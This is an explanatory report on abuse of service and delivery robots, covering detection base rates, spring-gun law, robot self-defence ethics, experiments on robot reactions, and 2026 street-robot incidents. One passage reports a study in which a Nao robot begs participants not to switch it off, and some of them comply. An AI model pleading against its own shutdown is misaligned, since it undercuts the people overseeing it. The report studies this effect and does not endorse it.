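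It then flags 9,900 of the 10,000 attacks and misses 100. It also flags 1 percent of the 990,000 innocent contacts, which is another 9,900, so half of the contacts it flags as attacks are innocent.

This happens because innocent contacts are so much more common than attacks. If p is the share of contacts that are attacks and a is the detector's accuracy on both kinds, the share of flags that are wrong is:

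(1 − p)(1 − a) / [(1 − p)(1 − a) + pa]

The table applies this to other invented cases. The third row uses the 80 percent accuracy of the network that distinguished bumping from squeezing, which is probably an easier task than judging intent.

| Share of contacts that are attacks | Detector accuracy | Attacks flagged | Innocent contacts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
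| 1% | 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1% | 80% | 8,000 | 198,000 | 96% |
| 20% | 99% | 198,000 | 8,000 | 4% |

The last row shows that the argument depends on the setting. A robot guarding a site where a fifth of all contacts are attacks would seldom flag an innocent person. Attacks are presumably much rarer in a hospital corridor. If 1 percent of contacts were attacks, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 innocent contacts for 99 percent of its flags to be right.

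Having the robot wait for a second blow would work very well if its errors were independent, but they would not be. With independent errors, if the 1,000,000 cases were encounters with two contacts each and the robot acted only when it flagged both, it would act against about 9,800 attackers and only 99 innocent people. In practice, whatever caused the first contact may also cause a second. A patient who stumbles into the robot with a walking frame may grab at it again to stay upright, and a nurse freeing a trapped foot will keep pulling. Somebody defending himself, as Shumailov nearly did, may well kick more than once.

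What the robot does when it makes an error matters more than the number of errors. In the original example, a slow cart that stops after every flag would stop needlessly 9,900 times, mostly causing a nuisance, while a robot that pushes people would push 9,900 innocent people. If one push in 100 caused a fall, which is also an invented figure, 99 of them would fall. People who move unsteadily would probably be overrepresented among those pushed, because they are more likely to make contact that looks like a blow.

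A robot that correctly identifies an attacker must still judge how much force to use. The same push might barely move a teenager but knock over a frail man. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, opposes building robots that use violent force on people. Cooney and colleagues report his argument that robots would struggle with cases involving people who are mentally ill, deaf or blind, and with ordinary objects, such as sticks, that can serve as weapons. A deaf person, for example, might seem to ignore the robot's spoken warning because they didn't hear it.

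Anderson and Shumailov draw a more useful lesson from computer security. They recommend that a machine-learning system switch to more cautious behaviour when it detects an attack, because engineers find it easier to detect attempts to fool the system than to make it immune. A robot in a corridor would then respond to suspicious contact by moving more slowly and gently.

### Spring guns and the law

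Courts dealt with machines that guard property by force long before robots could use force. One such machine is the spring gun, which fires when somebody trips a wire or opens a door. One of the best-known American spring gun cases is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971).

Bertha and Edward Briney owned a farmhouse that had stood empty for years. After about a decade of break-ins, boarded windows and "no trespass" signs, they wired a 20-gauge shotgun to a bedroom door in June 1967. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. He admitted he was "mad and tired of being tormented". Five weeks later Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and destroyed much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme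 Court of Iowa upheld the judgment.

The court approved the trial judge's instruction that an owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that will kill or cause great bodily injury. The instruction made exceptions for violent felonies, felonies punishable by death, and intruders who endangered human life. The court also quoted the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which an owner cannot use a mechanical device to do what he would have no right to do in person. Posting a warning sign does not give him that right.

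The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) also makes it an aggravated misdemeanour to set a spring gun or trap that is intended to be sprung by a person and can cause serious injury. A robot that strikes when kicked does not clearly fit this wording, because its owner would rather nobody set it off.

Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, raises the case's implications for security robots. The most obvious objection to comparing security robots to spring guns is that a spring gun fires at whoever opens the door. The Iowa court listed cases whose victims included a policeman who opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop and a boy at the window of a chili stand. According to Cooney and colleagues, the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh argues against treating future security robots like spring guns, because the robots will have some ability to distinguish deadly threats from innocent mistakes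 and petty crime.

Better recognition would have saved the policeman and the boy, but it wouldn't have helped the Brineys. Their gun shot a thief, who had pleaded guilty to larceny, and they still lost the lawsuit because the court objected to seriously injuring someone to protect property. A robot that identified every thief correctly would face the same limit.

The owner of a street robot is in a weaker legal position than the Brineys in several ways. Unlike Katko, who had no right to be in the house, a pedestrian has a right to be on the pavement. The robot also approaches the pedestrian and may cause the conflict itself. In the owner's favour, a robot is visible, can give a warning, and can use far less force than a shotgun. The Iowa rule does not forbid all force, so a robot might lawfully give a mild push if its owner could lawfully have done so in person. But an owner who was present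 could recognise that a supposed vandal was a confused patient, and the robot might not.

Justice Larson, who dissented, thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to injure an intruder or only to scare one. A robot company might similarly argue that it designed a robot's arm only to startle people. That argument would be weaker after the first injury, because the company would then know that the arm could hurt someone.

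### Force to protect a person

The case for force is much stronger when people are in danger, which is the situation the legal exceptions cover. If a man is stabbing somebody and a robot beside them does nothing, the victim may die. Cooney and colleagues define robot self-defence as force a robot uses to protect a person in its care from an immediate physical threat when safe retreat isn't possible. They exclude cases where a robot defends only itself, because people can repair or replace it.

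The survey covered 304 people in Japan and 307 in the United States. Removing incomplete or uniform answers left 299 Japanese and 249 American responses for analysis. Each person watched eight short animations, in random order, in which a defender stepped in after somebody attacked a victim. The defender was a human, a humanoid robot or a self-driving car, and the attacker was a human or a humanoid robot. The force ranged from pushing to firing a gun. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how acceptable they found the actions of the defender "who comes to the aid of the person being attacked".

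Acceptance fell below the midpoint only once, when Japanese participants rated the car. Participants gave the highest ratings to robots that pushed or disarmed an attacker using lethal force, and the lowest to the car and the robot that used lethal force. Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a humanoid one, while the Americans showed no significant preference. The Americans were more accepting of lethal force by a robot, and the Japanese were more accepting of robots that pushed or disarmed an attacker using lethal force.

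The survey shows that many people accept the idea of a robot defending somebody, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is identifying the attacker. The question told participants who the victim was, and the robot always identified the attacker correctly. A robot that arrived halfway through a real fight might find two people hitting each other and restrain the original victim. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to study cases with no clear attacker and cases where the robot tries to help but fails. The filtering was also uneven, removing 58 American responses but only five Japanese ones.

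Cooney and colleagues set demanding conditions for a robot to use force. The threat must be under way or imminent, and impossible to handle without force. The robot must judge that intervening will probably cause less harm than staying out, and it must have enough confidence in its own perception and movements. They don't expect robots to meet all these conditions soon.

Even a robot that met these conditions would be more dangerous during the rest of its working life. Cooney and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that defends somebody once or twice in its lifetime. To restrain a struggling man, it would need much stronger motors than it needs for cleaning, and perhaps a way to override the limits that normally stop it from hurting people. It would carry those motors and any override every day, near children and patients, and a software fault or a hacker could make it use them. Cooney and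 colleagues themselves warn that criminals might fake an attack in front of a robot to make it act.

A robot can do a lot for a victim without hitting anyone. It can call the police, sound an alarm, flash its lights, record the attacker, or open a door for the victim to escape through. It can also put itself between the attacker and the victim, though this is riskier. Even the simple measures have to be set up properly. Cooney and colleagues recount that in 2019 a woman pressed the emergency button on a Knightscope security robot to report a fight, but the button wasn't connected to the police.

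If stronger force is ever necessary, a human operator could make the decision, as in 2016, when American police used a manually controlled robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman. An operator can be wrong too, and may have a poor view of the scene, but a person will have judged the threat and can answer for the decision. Finding a trained operator for a cart or a cleaning robot would often take too long, so it is better for the robot to call for help.

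Some attacks on a robot also endanger a person. If a man drags away a robotic hospital cart that holds the only available dose of an urgent drug, protecting the cart also protects the patient. The moral case for force is then much stronger than the cart's price alone would justify, and the Iowa court's exception for danger to life might apply. But force would still have to be necessary, which it seldom would be in a hospital. The cart could report the theft at once, staff could chase the man, and the pharmacy might be able to prepare another dose.

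### What people accept

People seem to judge a robot more harshly than a human for fighting back when attacked. Bartneck and Keijsers used clips from a video by Corridor Digital, a production studio, in which a group of men torment a humanoid robot. The studio had filmed an actor in a motion-capture suit and replaced him with a computer-generated robot, so the researchers could show the same abuse with either a human or a robot victim. They recruited 166 people online and excluded those who already knew the video or found it unrealistic. That left 127, of whom 59 saw the human and 68 saw the robot.

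All participants watched 14 clips of abuse, some with gunfire, and then two clips in which the victim fought back. They rated each action on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". Their judgments of the abuse did not differ significantly between human and robot victims. But they judged fighting back as more immoral when the robot did it, mainly because they saw its response as more abusive.

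This is notable because the participants had just watched the robot being severely provoked, and the researchers had expected no difference. However, two clips of one humanoid are limited evidence for a general conclusion. If a box-shaped robot on wheels shoved somebody, people might see the shove as less abusive, or as a malfunction.

Ratings of rude robots follow a similar pattern. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues, 2024), 24 students at a Swedish university each sat beside a customer while a Pepper robot served them both. A researcher played the customer from a script, and a hidden operator controlled the robot. Each student experienced all four combinations of a polite or rude customer with a polite or rude robot.

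The students found the robot's rudeness more justifiable when the customer had been rude (3.21 out of 5) than when the customer had been polite (1.87), but they gave a higher rating, 4.12, to a robot that stayed polite to the rude customer. Retaliation also affected how safe the person at the next seat felt. With a rude customer, students rated their feeling of safety at 2.88 when the robot was rude back and 3.79 when it stayed polite.

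When the researchers asked about rude robots in general, 17 of the 24 students were partly or completely against a robot being rude to a rude person, mostly because a robot has no feelings to hurt. They were more forgiving of the robot they had just watched, and one student liked that it stood up for itself. Answers to an abstract survey question may therefore overstate how strongly people would object in the moment. But the experiment involved only words, and students who sympathized with a sarcastic robot waiter might feel differently if it shoved someone.

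A prototype from Japan explores a milder kind of physical response. Yonezawa, Yamazoe and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach*, programmed a small robot arm to react when somebody comes too close. It calculates a number called "dislike", which rises as the person approaches, and updates a running total ten times a second:

sₜ = nₜ + c·sₜ₋₁

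Here nₜ is the dislike at that moment, sₜ is the running total, and c is the share of the previous total that carries over. When the total passes a threshold, the arm pulls away, pushes the person away or makes a strike-like motion, depending on how dominant its programmed personality is. The researchers require any contact to be painless.

In one example, a friend's hand stays 30 cm from the arm, nₜ is 0.25, c is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.75. The total passes the threshold after seven updates, or 0.7 seconds. An acquaintance at the same distance never triggers the arm because the threshold for acquaintances is higher. The researchers set it higher, reasoning that people find it easier to show annoyance to friends. The arm cannot recognise people, so an operator has to enter the relationship beforehand.

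The researchers have not yet tested whether people accept being pushed by the arm. The arm also responds to closeness rather than to blows, so somebody reaching past it for a cup could set it off. In a hospital, the larger problem is that even a painless push can be dangerous. A push that a seated adult might barely notice could unbalance a patient with a walking frame, who is also more likely to have grabbed the robot for support.

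## Does shutting down discourage abuse or encourage it?

The most direct test of whether stopping discourages abuse used a robot tortoise called Shelly. Naver Labs, a South Korean robotics laboratory, developed it with two universities for five to seven children to play with at once. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn*, Shelly has lights and vibration sensors in its shell, and a head and four limbs that wiggle. If a child hits, kicks or lifts it, Shelly pulls in its head and limbs and turns off its lights for 14 seconds.

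### How long the tortoise hides

Children abused the robot Shelly significantly less when it hid for 14 seconds than when it did not hide. When it hid for only 7 seconds, abuse increased because the children treated the hiding as a reward. When it hid for 28 seconds, they got bored and left. *Designing Shelly* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) concludes that hiding for an appropriate time reduces abuse while keeping children engaged.

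IEEE Spectrum's account doesn't make clear whether children abused the robot more when it hid for 7 seconds than when it didn't hide at all, or only more than when it hid for 14 seconds. If the 7-second version was worse only than the 14-second one, a short stop is a weak deterrent. But if it was also worse than no hiding, a short stop gives children a reason to hit the robot, and ignoring the blow would work better. The researchers' explanation fits the second reading, since children who enjoy making a tortoise hide have more reason to hit it than children who get no reaction.

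The 14-second version seems to have worked by taking away something the children wanted. Jason Choi of Naver Labs told IEEE Spectrum that when one child's blow ended the game, others who wanted to keep playing complained, and eventually restrained that child if the hitting went on. Some children who had met Shelly at earlier tests told newcomers to pet it and not hit it. But when one child started beating the shell, others sometimes joined in.

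The researchers told the children beforehand that Shelly would get scared and hide if they abused it. The experiment tested hiding combined with this explanation and pressure from playmates. A teenager who kicks a delivery robot hasn't heard such an explanation, and his friends may be cheering him on.

Ku and colleagues' two-page paper calls its evaluation "early stage". Neither its abstract nor IEEE Spectrum's article gives the number of children or explains how the team measured abuse. The measure matters because hiding also gives children fewer chances to provoke a reaction. A child who hits Shelly as soon as it emerges can make it hide about eight times a minute if it hides for 7 seconds, but only about four times if it hides for 14. Some of the difference between the two versions could therefore reflect fewer opportunities rather than less interest in hitting.

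Choi believes that the children also learned not to abuse other robots, but his team did not test this. The lesson would not work for every age, because most of the two- to four-year-olds did not understand that hitting the robot was wrong, and often beat it until their parents told them to stop.

Shelly's sensors and motors kept working and it resumed by itself, so it did not fully shut down. In the experiments with adults, robots that "shut down" also paused only briefly, for 10 or 15 seconds. A hospital cart that stays off until a technician arrives is a very different case. The nearest evidence is the 28-second version of Shelly, and how to interpret it depends on what the robot is for. Children walking away is a failure for a toy, but it is what the owner of a delivery robot wants, provided the robot then sets off again. A long, boring stop might deter abuse quite well, though it would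 make the delivery late.

A delivery robot also has less to withhold than a toy, since few passers-by want anything from it. To get round this, Choi suggested that AROUND, another Naver Labs robot, which moves about indoors on service tasks, could greet people cordially and stop greeting them when it detects abuse. A robot could then apply the lesson from Shelly while continuing to work.

### Children's motives, and running away from them

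Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had abused the robot in the Osaka shopping complex. Only 13 percent of the children called the robot machine-like, according to IEEE Spectrum. Choi says the children gave curiosity, enjoyment and the example of other children as their main reasons, and that his team saw all three motives around Shelly.

A protective stop may satisfy a child's curiosity or increase it. Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, summarise earlier fieldwork in which people first blocked a robot's sensors or hit its bumpers to see how it would respond, then went on to abuse it. Stopping is one such response, and a child who finds that pressing a rubber strip halts a heavy machine will probably want to show a friend.

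Warnings have not worked well with children. AROUND played warning sounds when it detected abuse, but Choi says they did not effectively reduce it. He thinks verbal warnings and attempts to escape make children more curious, so they continue. The Osaka researchers also found it hard to persuade children to stop blocking or abusing their robot, so they tried having the robot escape instead.

Dražen Brščić and colleagues based their escape method on how they had seen children treat their robot, a remote-controlled Robovie 2. One child called it an idiot eight times, and children hit its head with a bottle a couple of times. The researchers then built a statistical model and a computer simulation, which indicated that abuse happened mainly when children were in groups with no adults nearby. The escape software estimates the risk of abuse from the length of the encounter and the number and height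 of pedestrians nearby. If the risk is high, it steers the robot towards adults.

Choi's objection to escape applies less to a robot that drives towards adults than to one that simply backs away, which gives children something to chase. Driving towards adults also changes who is watching, and the absence of adults is a main condition for abuse in the model. A robot that stops remains with the same unsupervised group. IEEE Spectrum gives no figure for how much abuse the escape software prevented, so its advantage over stopping is plausible but unproven.

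All the evidence so far on hiding, warning sounds and escape comes from children. Nobody appears to have repeated the Shelly experiment with adults. Doing so could be difficult because ethics boards may object to an experiment that requires people to abuse something, and adults tend to behave well when they know a researcher is watching.

### Why adults kick robots

Lindsay Ouellette, a social psychologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, avoided part of this problem by studying how willing people were to kick a food delivery robot. Her dissertation covers four experiments. She distinguishes instrumental violence, where a person hurts the robot to gain money, status or attention, from moral violence, where the person thinks the robot deserves it for being slow, blocking the way or malfunctioning.

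Money was the stronger motive. In Temple Now (2026), Ouellette says that people may call kicking a robot wrong and out of character but will do it for $100. She told Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, that the results surprised her because she had expected a malfunctioning robot to attract more abuse. Telling people about jobs lost to robots did not change their willingness to kick one either.

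This is mildly good news for robots that stop. A robot standing still on a pavement looks broken and gets in the way, and if either strongly provoked people, stopping would invite more abuse. But Ouellette's result compares motives in a laboratory, and it does not show that a blocked pedestrian stays calm. She also counts failing to help a stuck robot as a type of abuse, and a robot that needs a passer-by to free or restart it would be exposed to that.

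Few people outside a laboratory are offered $100 to kick a robot, but some may do it for attention on social media, which Ouellette and her adviser, Donald Hantula, see as a major motive. Billy Penn mentions a robotics company that sued the streamer IShowSpeed for damaging its robot during a live broadcast. In *Rage against robots*, Oravec warns that videos of attacks may lead others to copy them. A robot that collapses or goes dark when kicked probably makes a better video than one that pauses and rolls on. How a robot stops could therefore matter as much as whether it stops, and a quiet halt without dramatic lights or sounds would give the attacker less to show.

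Companies often put faces on delivery robots to make people like them. Ouellette found that people were about as willing to harm a robot with human features as one without, so a friendly face may do little to protect a robot. However, her 2025 conference abstract in *From Fiction to Friction* reports that describing robots in dehumanising terms increased aggression.

Some adults want to break robots. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, researchers asked people to strike a robot and then told them they did not have to. One participant reasoned that the experiment was necessary to find out whether the robot worked. Another had heard that the robot was hard to break and said, "I wanted to be the first to properly break it." If a robot shuts down after a blow, that person will think he has succeeded, though he may also stop hitting it.

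Instructions from an authority can have the same effect as money. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* describes a robot version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. Every participant in the robot version went to the maximum of 450 volts. A robot's reaction can have little influence on people who have a strong outside reason to hurt it.

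### Pleas and threats aimed at adults

When the incentive is weaker, a robot's reaction can change what people do. Marieke Wieringa and colleagues gave participants, presumably adults, a choice between doing a boring task and shaking a robot. The longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. According to Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, most had no problem shaking the robot when it was silent, but chose the boring task once it made pitiful sounds.

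This is some of the best evidence on how the person doing the harm behaves, and it counts against a silent shutdown. A robot that has switched off makes no sound, and people found a silent robot easy to shake. The comparison is imperfect because the silent robot never reacted, whereas a robot that goes limp or dark after a blow has visibly changed. Researchers could test this simply by adding a version that switches off when shaken and checking whether adults shake it more or less than the silent one.

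Wieringa worries that a company could use pitiful sounds to sell things, for example with a virtual pet that customers must pay to feed. She wants governments to regulate when machines may express emotions, but she opposes a complete ban. Most of her participants thought that robots should respond realistically to mistreatment, because this signals that violence is not acceptable.

Pleas also made adults hesitate to switch a robot off. In one experiment, researchers asked people to turn off a small humanoid Nao robot, which begged about half of them not to. World Economic Forum (2018) reports that those who heard the plea took about three times as long to decide, and 13 left the robot on. People were more likely to leave it on if it had not been sociable earlier, which the researchers suggest made the plea more surprising. If the effect depends on surprise, it would probably fade for nurses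 who hear the same plea every week. The experiment also involved pressing an off switch, which is gentler than kicking.

Some designers have tried to turn such findings into rules. Selina Layer and Kathrin Pollmann, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAO, wrote a set of design patterns, which are reusable recipes for how a robot should behave in a given situation. Their *Reaction to physical assault* offers two messages for a robot that somebody has kicked or hit: "Vandalism can have legal consequences" and "I don't like being damaged." The two were similarly effective, though perhaps for different reasons. The legal message makes the robot seem like a tool and draws attention to what might happen to the attacker, while the message about feelings may work better on empathetic people.

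For repeated or forceful attacks, Layer and Pollmann recommend in *Reaction to vandalism* that the robot say "I will contact my control center" while a screen shows it making the connection. This was significantly more effective than the other combinations of speech, sound and display. They also advise building a system that actually detects and reports vandalism, so that a human operator can step in. Such a system seems important for deterrence too, since regular attackers would otherwise soon learn that nobody comes.

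Both patterns are labelled "initially validated through empirical user studies", which is much weaker evidence than a trial against drunk or determined attackers. Some people laughed at the pleas of the Nao robot that offered gifts.

A robot that shuts down completely can't deliver any of these messages. If a plea or a credible call for help deters adults better than silence, a full shutdown may leave the robot less able to discourage an attack.

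Ending an interaction can also provoke abuse. The cathedral robot received a sexist insult for ending a conversation, which it did under a rule that its designers had agreed with the cathedral's staff. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* calls the insult particularly unexpected in a place where people usually show respect. This was one incident in a three-day trial, recorded in a researcher's field notes, so it doesn't show how often ending an interaction provokes abuse. It may matter that the children playing with Shelly knew why the tortoise had hidden and wanted it back, while the cathedral's visitors may have felt snubbed.

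### Whether bystanders help a robot that shuts down

A shutdown might also reduce abuse indirectly by leading other people to step in. Tan and colleagues took this idea from research on school bullying, in which other children intervened in 20 to 25 percent of episodes. In a separate study of elementary school children, such interventions stopped the bullying more than half the time.

The experiment involved 56 adults in the United States, 48 of whom produced valid sessions. Each participant sat next to a 24-year-old man who posed as another participant but was working for the researchers. The two took turns matching Braille symbols to letters in front of Cozmo, a small toy robot with an expressive face. The man deliberately gave wrong answers and took his annoyance out on Cozmo. He began with insults such as "stupid toy", then lifted the robot, pushed its head down, shook it and knocked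 it over.

For a third of the participants, Cozmo ignored the abuse. For another third, it acted sad during the insults and angry during the physical abuse. For the rest, it looked sad, then its face went blank, its head dropped, and it ignored all commands for 15 seconds. In half of the sessions, the robot also reacted happily or sadly to people's answers in the Braille task, so there were eight people in each of the six combinations.

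The shutdown changed how people felt. Those who saw it rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.63 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the emotional robot and 5.06 for the one that ignored the abuse. They also reported more personal distress than people who saw the emotional robot (5.71 versus 4.46). The paper's abstract also reports more distress than with the robot that ignored the abuse, but that difference was not significant in the analysis.

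The shutdown did not significantly change what people did. Across all conditions, 27 of the 48 participants said something to discourage the abuse, though nobody explicitly told the man to stop. When he knocked the robot over, 45 people set it upright, 38 of them in front of him, after about seven seconds on average. Because so many people helped anyway, a shutdown could not have increased the number much. Tan and colleagues calculated that they would have needed about 1,200 participants for the differences between conditions in how people righted the robot to be statistically significant.

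They nevertheless conclude that the shutdown seemed the most effective way to motivate people to help. They base this on people's feelings, but the shutdown did not lead to measurably more help. It also began with a sad display, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the display from that of stopping. Because the man followed a script, the experiment also could not show whether a shutdown makes a real abuser give up.

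The experiment gives a reason to avoid angry displays. All five comments that called the robot annoying came from people who had seen the emotional version, which kept making unpleasant noises. The researchers also suspect that anger made the robot look able to defend itself. Of the 21 people who said they had not intervened, several saw no mistreatment or did not think it was their place to object, including one who wrote that how someone treats an object is their own business.

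Tan and colleagues' results are more useful for predicting whether bystanders will speak up or get help than whether they will physically rescue a large robot. One person can set Cozmo upright with one hand. Lifting a hospital robot as heavy as a Moxi would take several people, who could hurt their backs, and whoever knocked it over might turn on them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their participants faced no such threat.

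A later experiment at Yale also used a shutdown but did not test its effect. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes how Joe Connolly and colleagues had each participant build structures from wooden blocks with three Cozmo robots and a researcher who posed as a second participant. One robot kept making mistakes. The researcher called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it and threw it across the table. Each time, the robot showed a sad face and shut down for 10 seconds. In one condition the other two robots did nothing, and in the other they turned towards it and looked sad.

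The experiment's 30 participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad. They did not report more empathy or judge the abuse to be worse, so the reason is uncertain. In the sad condition, the researcher also remarked that the other robots "looked sad for him". The remark alone may have encouraged people to object by drawing attention to the abuse.

Marynel Vázquez, who worked on both Cozmo experiments, recommends that a mistreated robot express sadness and shut down for a few seconds. She told IEEE Spectrum that the strategy was also effective at Yale. People there often helped the abused robot, but it shut down in both conditions, so they might have helped just as often if it had stayed on. The reasons people gave for not intervening had little to do with the robot's response. Six thought it unnecessary because the robots had no feelings or would not break, five felt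 shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the man, and two feared disrupting the task.

A pilot for the same experiment showed that a bystander can join in the abuse. The researchers had programmed the robot to destroy a structure that the two people had already built. After watching the researcher abuse it, one participant mildly mistreated a robot too. The team made the robot's mistakes less drastic before the main experiment. A hospital robot that stops in a doorway several times a day might lose people's sympathy in a similar way.

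### Sympathy for a machine on wheels

Most of this evidence concerns small robots with faces, and observers care less about some other kinds. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, people watched videos of three robots being abused. Those who watched the two-legged robot reported more guilt (3.46 on average) than those who watched the spider (2.70), even though the spider's abuser tore off its legs one by one and the other robots were mainly kicked and shoved. The experiment did not compare a robot that shut down with one that stayed on, and viewers could not intervene.

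In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) divided the same 201 people by moral outlook into those who put more weight on care and fairness and those who put relatively more on loyalty, authority and purity. The effect of robot type on anger did not differ significantly between the two groups, but their reasoning did differ. After watching the more human-like robots, people in the second group often judged the attacker's character, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" One participant in the first group called it a moral failing to mistreat things that "can't fight back". A robot that shuts down is plainly helpless, which may partly explain why the shutdown distressed people in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

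A robot may not need a sad face to get some of this sympathy. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) found that people attributed a greater capacity for pain to a robot when somebody harmed it than when nobody did. They found no evidence that the effect depended on whether the robot could detect and simulate emotions.

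Even so, people who saw the spider robot mostly treated the matter as property damage, whatever their moral outlook, and rejected special protection for it. Bystanders would probably see a box on wheels in much the same way. They might report the damage to the hospital or company that owns it, but these experiments offer little support for a shutdown that relies on bystanders' pity to end an attack.

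## What happens to street robots that stop when people interfere?

Delivery companies already use a mild version of the stopping rule on city pavements. Avride, whose robots carry Uber Eats orders, told Fox News that in most cases its robots "simply stop and wait if someone approaches or interferes" and resume their route once the interaction ends. Avride said people usually satisfy their curiosity within a minute or so and move on.

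The robot stays switched on during this pause, so its sensors, radio and cargo lock keep working. If somebody tries to force the lid open or steal the robot, it alerts a remote operator, who can look through its sensors and decide what to do. Avride's support staff can also take control in extraordinary situations.

Other companies add more active responses. Starship Technologies said in a 2023 statement, quoted by Interesting Engineering, that its robots try to steer round anyone who blocks them or politely ask the person to move. Each robot has 12 cameras, and a loud siren in case the situation escalates. Coco's robots also have an alarm, which "tends to deter tampering", operations manager Jonathan Boeri told Semafor (*Robot companies contend with human mischief*, 2026). This is only his impression, and warning sounds did little to stop the children who abused Naver Labs' AROUND. When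 a Coco robot needs help, a remote operator can take over in under 300 milliseconds, according to Sacra's *Ground robots win on reliability*.

Serve Robotics relies more on sturdiness. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, told Semafor that Serve builds its robots to cope with being kicked over. The company doesn't call the police or try to identify the attacker unless the situation is dangerous.

Street robots survive a fall more easily than they get up from one, so a robot that tips over depends on strangers or a repair crew, however good its software is. The Business Times describes a delivery robot lying face down on a pavement in Los Angeles, unable to right itself. A passer-by named Jag Gonzalez stood it up, and three hours later he found the same robot on another corner, where a man was kicking it.

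### Attacks and blockades in 2026

Avride's robots reached Philadelphia in March 2026. They cost about $10,000 each and travel at up to 5 mph (8 km/h), according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026). Within weeks, one pedestrian had sat on a robot during a delivery and another had written "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. In late March, attackers kicked a robot over around midnight. Fox News, citing a local television station, reports that they then put it back on its wheels.

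Waiting sometimes works as Avride describes. *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes a group of middle-school-aged children surrounding a robot and shouting "clanker", a slur for robots. The robot stopped, an adult shooed the children away, and the robot continued over the crossing. Nobody was hurt and the delay was short, but the encounter ended because an adult intervened. The Osaka researchers had programmed their robot to seek out adults for this reason.

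The robots do not always stop. Li Gordon-Washington, 25, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that one bumped into her from behind while she waited at a junction. She reflexively kicked the robot, which weighs about 150 pounds (68 kg), and it kept coming at her "like once or twice more". She walked away with a scratch when the light changed. Her account closely resembles Shumailov's encounter in Berkeley. If her account is accurate, neither the first contact nor the kick stopped the robot for long, though it does not establish what the robot's sensors registered.

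A person can also hold up a robot without touching it. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, spent months standing in front of Philadelphia's delivery robots to protest against companies replacing delivery workers. Police arrested her for disorderly conduct on 14 October after she refused to step aside (Hunt, 2026, *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*). She usually delays a robot by 10 to 15 minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*.

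Marvin's protest shows how easily one person can defeat the stopping rule, but it is also good evidence that the rule is safe. At 78, she repeatedly stood in the path of a machine that probably weighs more than she does, apparently without injury. A robot that nudged past her could have broken her hip, while stopping risked only a late lunch delivery.

Lindsay Ouellette and Donald Hantula told Billy Penn that people had attacked mobile robots all over the country long before Avride's arrived in Philadelphia. The Business Times lists a crowd that surrounded and pounded a robot in Los Angeles, a man in Miami who tried to throw one off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento who filmed themselves slamming one onto the pavement. The Sacramento video drew nearly 2.5 million views.

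Arrests are rare. Philadelphia police did not investigate the sitting or the midnight kick, but said vandals could face charges of criminal mischief. In Hollister, California, two men allegedly struck robots that were surveying pavements for the city, and one robot recorded an attack on another. CBS News' *California pair accused of hitting, pouring beer on robots analyzing sidewalks* reports that police arrested both men for unrelated incidents and later identified them as the vandalism suspects.

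The only injury reported in these incidents was Gordon-Washington's, from a robot that kept moving. The companies seem to have changed little in response. Avride said the vandalism had not affected its plans to expand in Philadelphia, and executives at Serve and Coco told Semafor the abuse was too rare to be a notable cost.

### Incident rates and completion rates

The most quoted vandalism figure comes from Kiwibot, whose small robots began delivering food in Berkeley in 2017. Its chief executive, Felipe Chávez, said that about 1,600 of the first 80,000 deliveries there (2 percent) involved reported vandalism, according to The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?* The figure still circulates, and Wilkins repeats it on the technology site Futurism alongside a cost of $2,500 per robot. But it is several years old, covers one university city, and comes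 from the company's own count.

Kashani gave Semafor a lower figure for Serve, saying that less than 1 percent of 100,000 trips had problems. He did not specify the period or what counted as a problem. The two companies' rates can't be compared fairly because Kiwibot counted reported vandalism and Serve may have used a different threshold.

Serve also publicises the share of deliveries it completes. In 2023 it claimed 99.9 percent, according to Interesting Engineering. Jacobs writes in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate* that Kashani more recently answered reports of hostility by pointing out that 99.8 percent of scheduled deliveries succeed.

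A completion rate is a poor measure of hostility, because most interference doesn't prevent the delivery and some deliveries fail without any interference. A Coco robot in Miami malfunctioned and stopped on railway tracks, where a train destroyed it, according to Landymore in *Delivery Robot Allegedly Smashes Through Bus Stop Window*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people interfere with 900 of 100,000 trips, that 50 of those deliveries fail, and that another 150 fail for other reasons. The company could truthfully report interference on 0.9 percent of trips and a completion rate of 99.8 percent. If interference tripled and the same share of the affected deliveries failed, the completion rate would drop only to 99.7 percent.

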